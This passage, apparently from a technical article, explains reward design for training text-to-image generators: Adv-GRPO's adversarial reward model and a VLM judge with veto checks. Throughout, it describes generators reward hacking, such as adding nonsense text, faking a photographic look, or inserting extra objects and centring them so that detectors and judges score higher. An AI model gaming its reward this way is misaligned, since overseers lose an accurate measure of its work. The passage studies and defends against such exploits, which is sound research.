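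ArtifactReward is itself a fixed model, so further training could teach the generator to make pictures that it wrongly accepts. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Adv-GRPO, that trains the reward model along with the generator to avoid this. The method uses reference pictures from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. If the reward model starts to score the trained generator's pictures higher than the references, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking. The reward model is then trained to tell the two sets apart, with the references as good examples and the generator's pictures as bad ones, so an exploit stops raising the score after a while.

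This works for reward models that can learn, such as those that predict human preferences. It doesn't work for a fixed rule like the edit distance of a text reader. For such rules, Mao and colleagues mix two scores:

R = λ · R_rule + (1 − λ) · sim(picture, reference)

Here sim is the CLIP similarity between the picture and a reference for the same prompt. An ugly picture therefore loses some reward even if the letters on its sign are right.

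Twelve expert raters compared pictures from Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO. Both methods had a text accuracy of 0.91, but the raters found Adv-GRPO's pictures more beautiful in 85.3% of comparisons. Compared with the untrained generator, Adv-GRPO's pictures matched the prompt better in 77.6% of comparisons, but the text reward still made them slightly less attractive. Mao and colleagues are also less positive than Liu and colleagues about the penalty for drifting. In their test, Flow-GRPO with the penalty reached a text accuracy of only 0.80, compared with the 0.92 that Liu and colleagues report. Mao and colleagues found the penalty hard to tune, because a strong one limits learning and a weak one doesn't prevent reward hacking.

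Another version of Adv-GRPO uses a reward based on DINOv2, an image encoder that turns a picture into vectors. Unlike Grounding DINO, it takes no text and returns no boxes. A small trained component uses the vectors to estimate whether a picture looks like one of the references. Training on this reward raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, and raters preferred the new pictures for beauty 72.4% of the time. These gains are much smaller than those from training directly on a text reader or detector, but they came without a rule that the generator could exploit. The references still limit the results, because a generator that learns to imitate Qwen-Image will probably also learn its faults.

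### One judge for every check

By October 2026, some developers had dropped the detector altogether. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the generators FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 with one VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, answering all the yes/no questions. The reward has these parts:

- **Preference:** a model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people choose between two pictures without knowing which generators made them.
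- **Requested content:** a list of questions about what the prompt asks for, 18 per prompt on average. The score is the share answered "yes". If there is no dog, the question about the dog's colour automatically counts as "no".
- **Unwanted content:** questions about things that should not be in the picture. These apply only to prompts that leave little freedom, such as a logo with "no background".
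- **Known exploits:** checks for reward hacking that the team had already found.

To find the exploits, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev without the last part and looked at 205 pictures that had lost to the original generator's. Two faults kept appearing. Some pictures contained unrequested nonsense text, and some looked like photographs although the prompt was for a drawing. To check for the first fault, the judge gets a question about the picture alone. To check for the second, it decides whether that picture or one from the original generator looks more like a photograph.

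These checks work as vetoes. If z is the preference score, measured relative to the average, and v is 1 when a check finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the new score is

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

If a picture contains nonsense text, a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. A picture without nonsense text gets no bonus, so the check doesn't give the generator a new score to maximize. When Ban and colleagues instead added the checks to the reward as a bonus, the result was clearly worse.

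The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev's picture to the original's. At 50%, training has made no difference.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Older recipe with stages for GenEval and a text reader | 29.0% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% |
| Unwanted content added | 64.2% |
| Vetoes added | 63.5% |
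| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% |

The first row doesn't isolate the effect of detectors, because the older recipe also used other preference models and far fewer kinds of prompt for its tool-based stages. The vetoes made almost no difference to the overall result, although the generator trained with them won more often on clean text and faithfulness to the prompt.

Human votes give a more independent test than Gemini, because a Gemini model also wrote the questions used in training. On Arena, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 in its final version. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the final version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, a gain close to the margin of error.

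### What changes when judges replace tools

The largest gain is that the reward can cover more. GenEval's detector can check for a bench, but not for a storybook style or the absence of unnecessary decoration. New exploits are also easier to block. Ban and colleagues only had to describe an exploit in a sentence, whereas a detector can't be queried for "a dog that looks pasted in".

Generators can learn to exploit judges too. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator on scores for preference and requested content, it added extra objects that made the requested things easier to recognise. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam above a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Placing objects in the centre of the picture to raise Grounding DINO's score is the same kind of shortcut. Adding the question about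 unwanted content reduced the problem, but people had to notice it first.

Using one judge for everything also removes a safeguard, since a detector would make different mistakes. Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions about content and exploits, and the Arena preference model is also built on it. If Qwen tends to overlook an extra finger, every part of the reward may miss it. The judge gives one-word answers, so a person has no box to inspect. Ban and colleagues did not have people check the questions about requested content, so some of them may be wrong.

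The time a judge takes per question also adds up during training. FLUX.2-dev was trained for 150 rounds, each producing 1,152 pictures. With 18 questions per picture, the judge had to give up to about 21,000 answers per round. The program can save some time by putting several questions into one request.

Ban and colleagues kept part of the older approach for Ideogram-4 because training had damaged the generator's lettering. A VLM transcribes all the text in the picture without access to the prompt, so it can't simply repeat the requested words. A program then compares the transcript with those words. Half of the score depends on an exact match, and the rest gives credit for similar strings and for single words that appear anywhere. The VLM could still correct a misspelt word while transcribing it, which would reward the generator for the misspelling.
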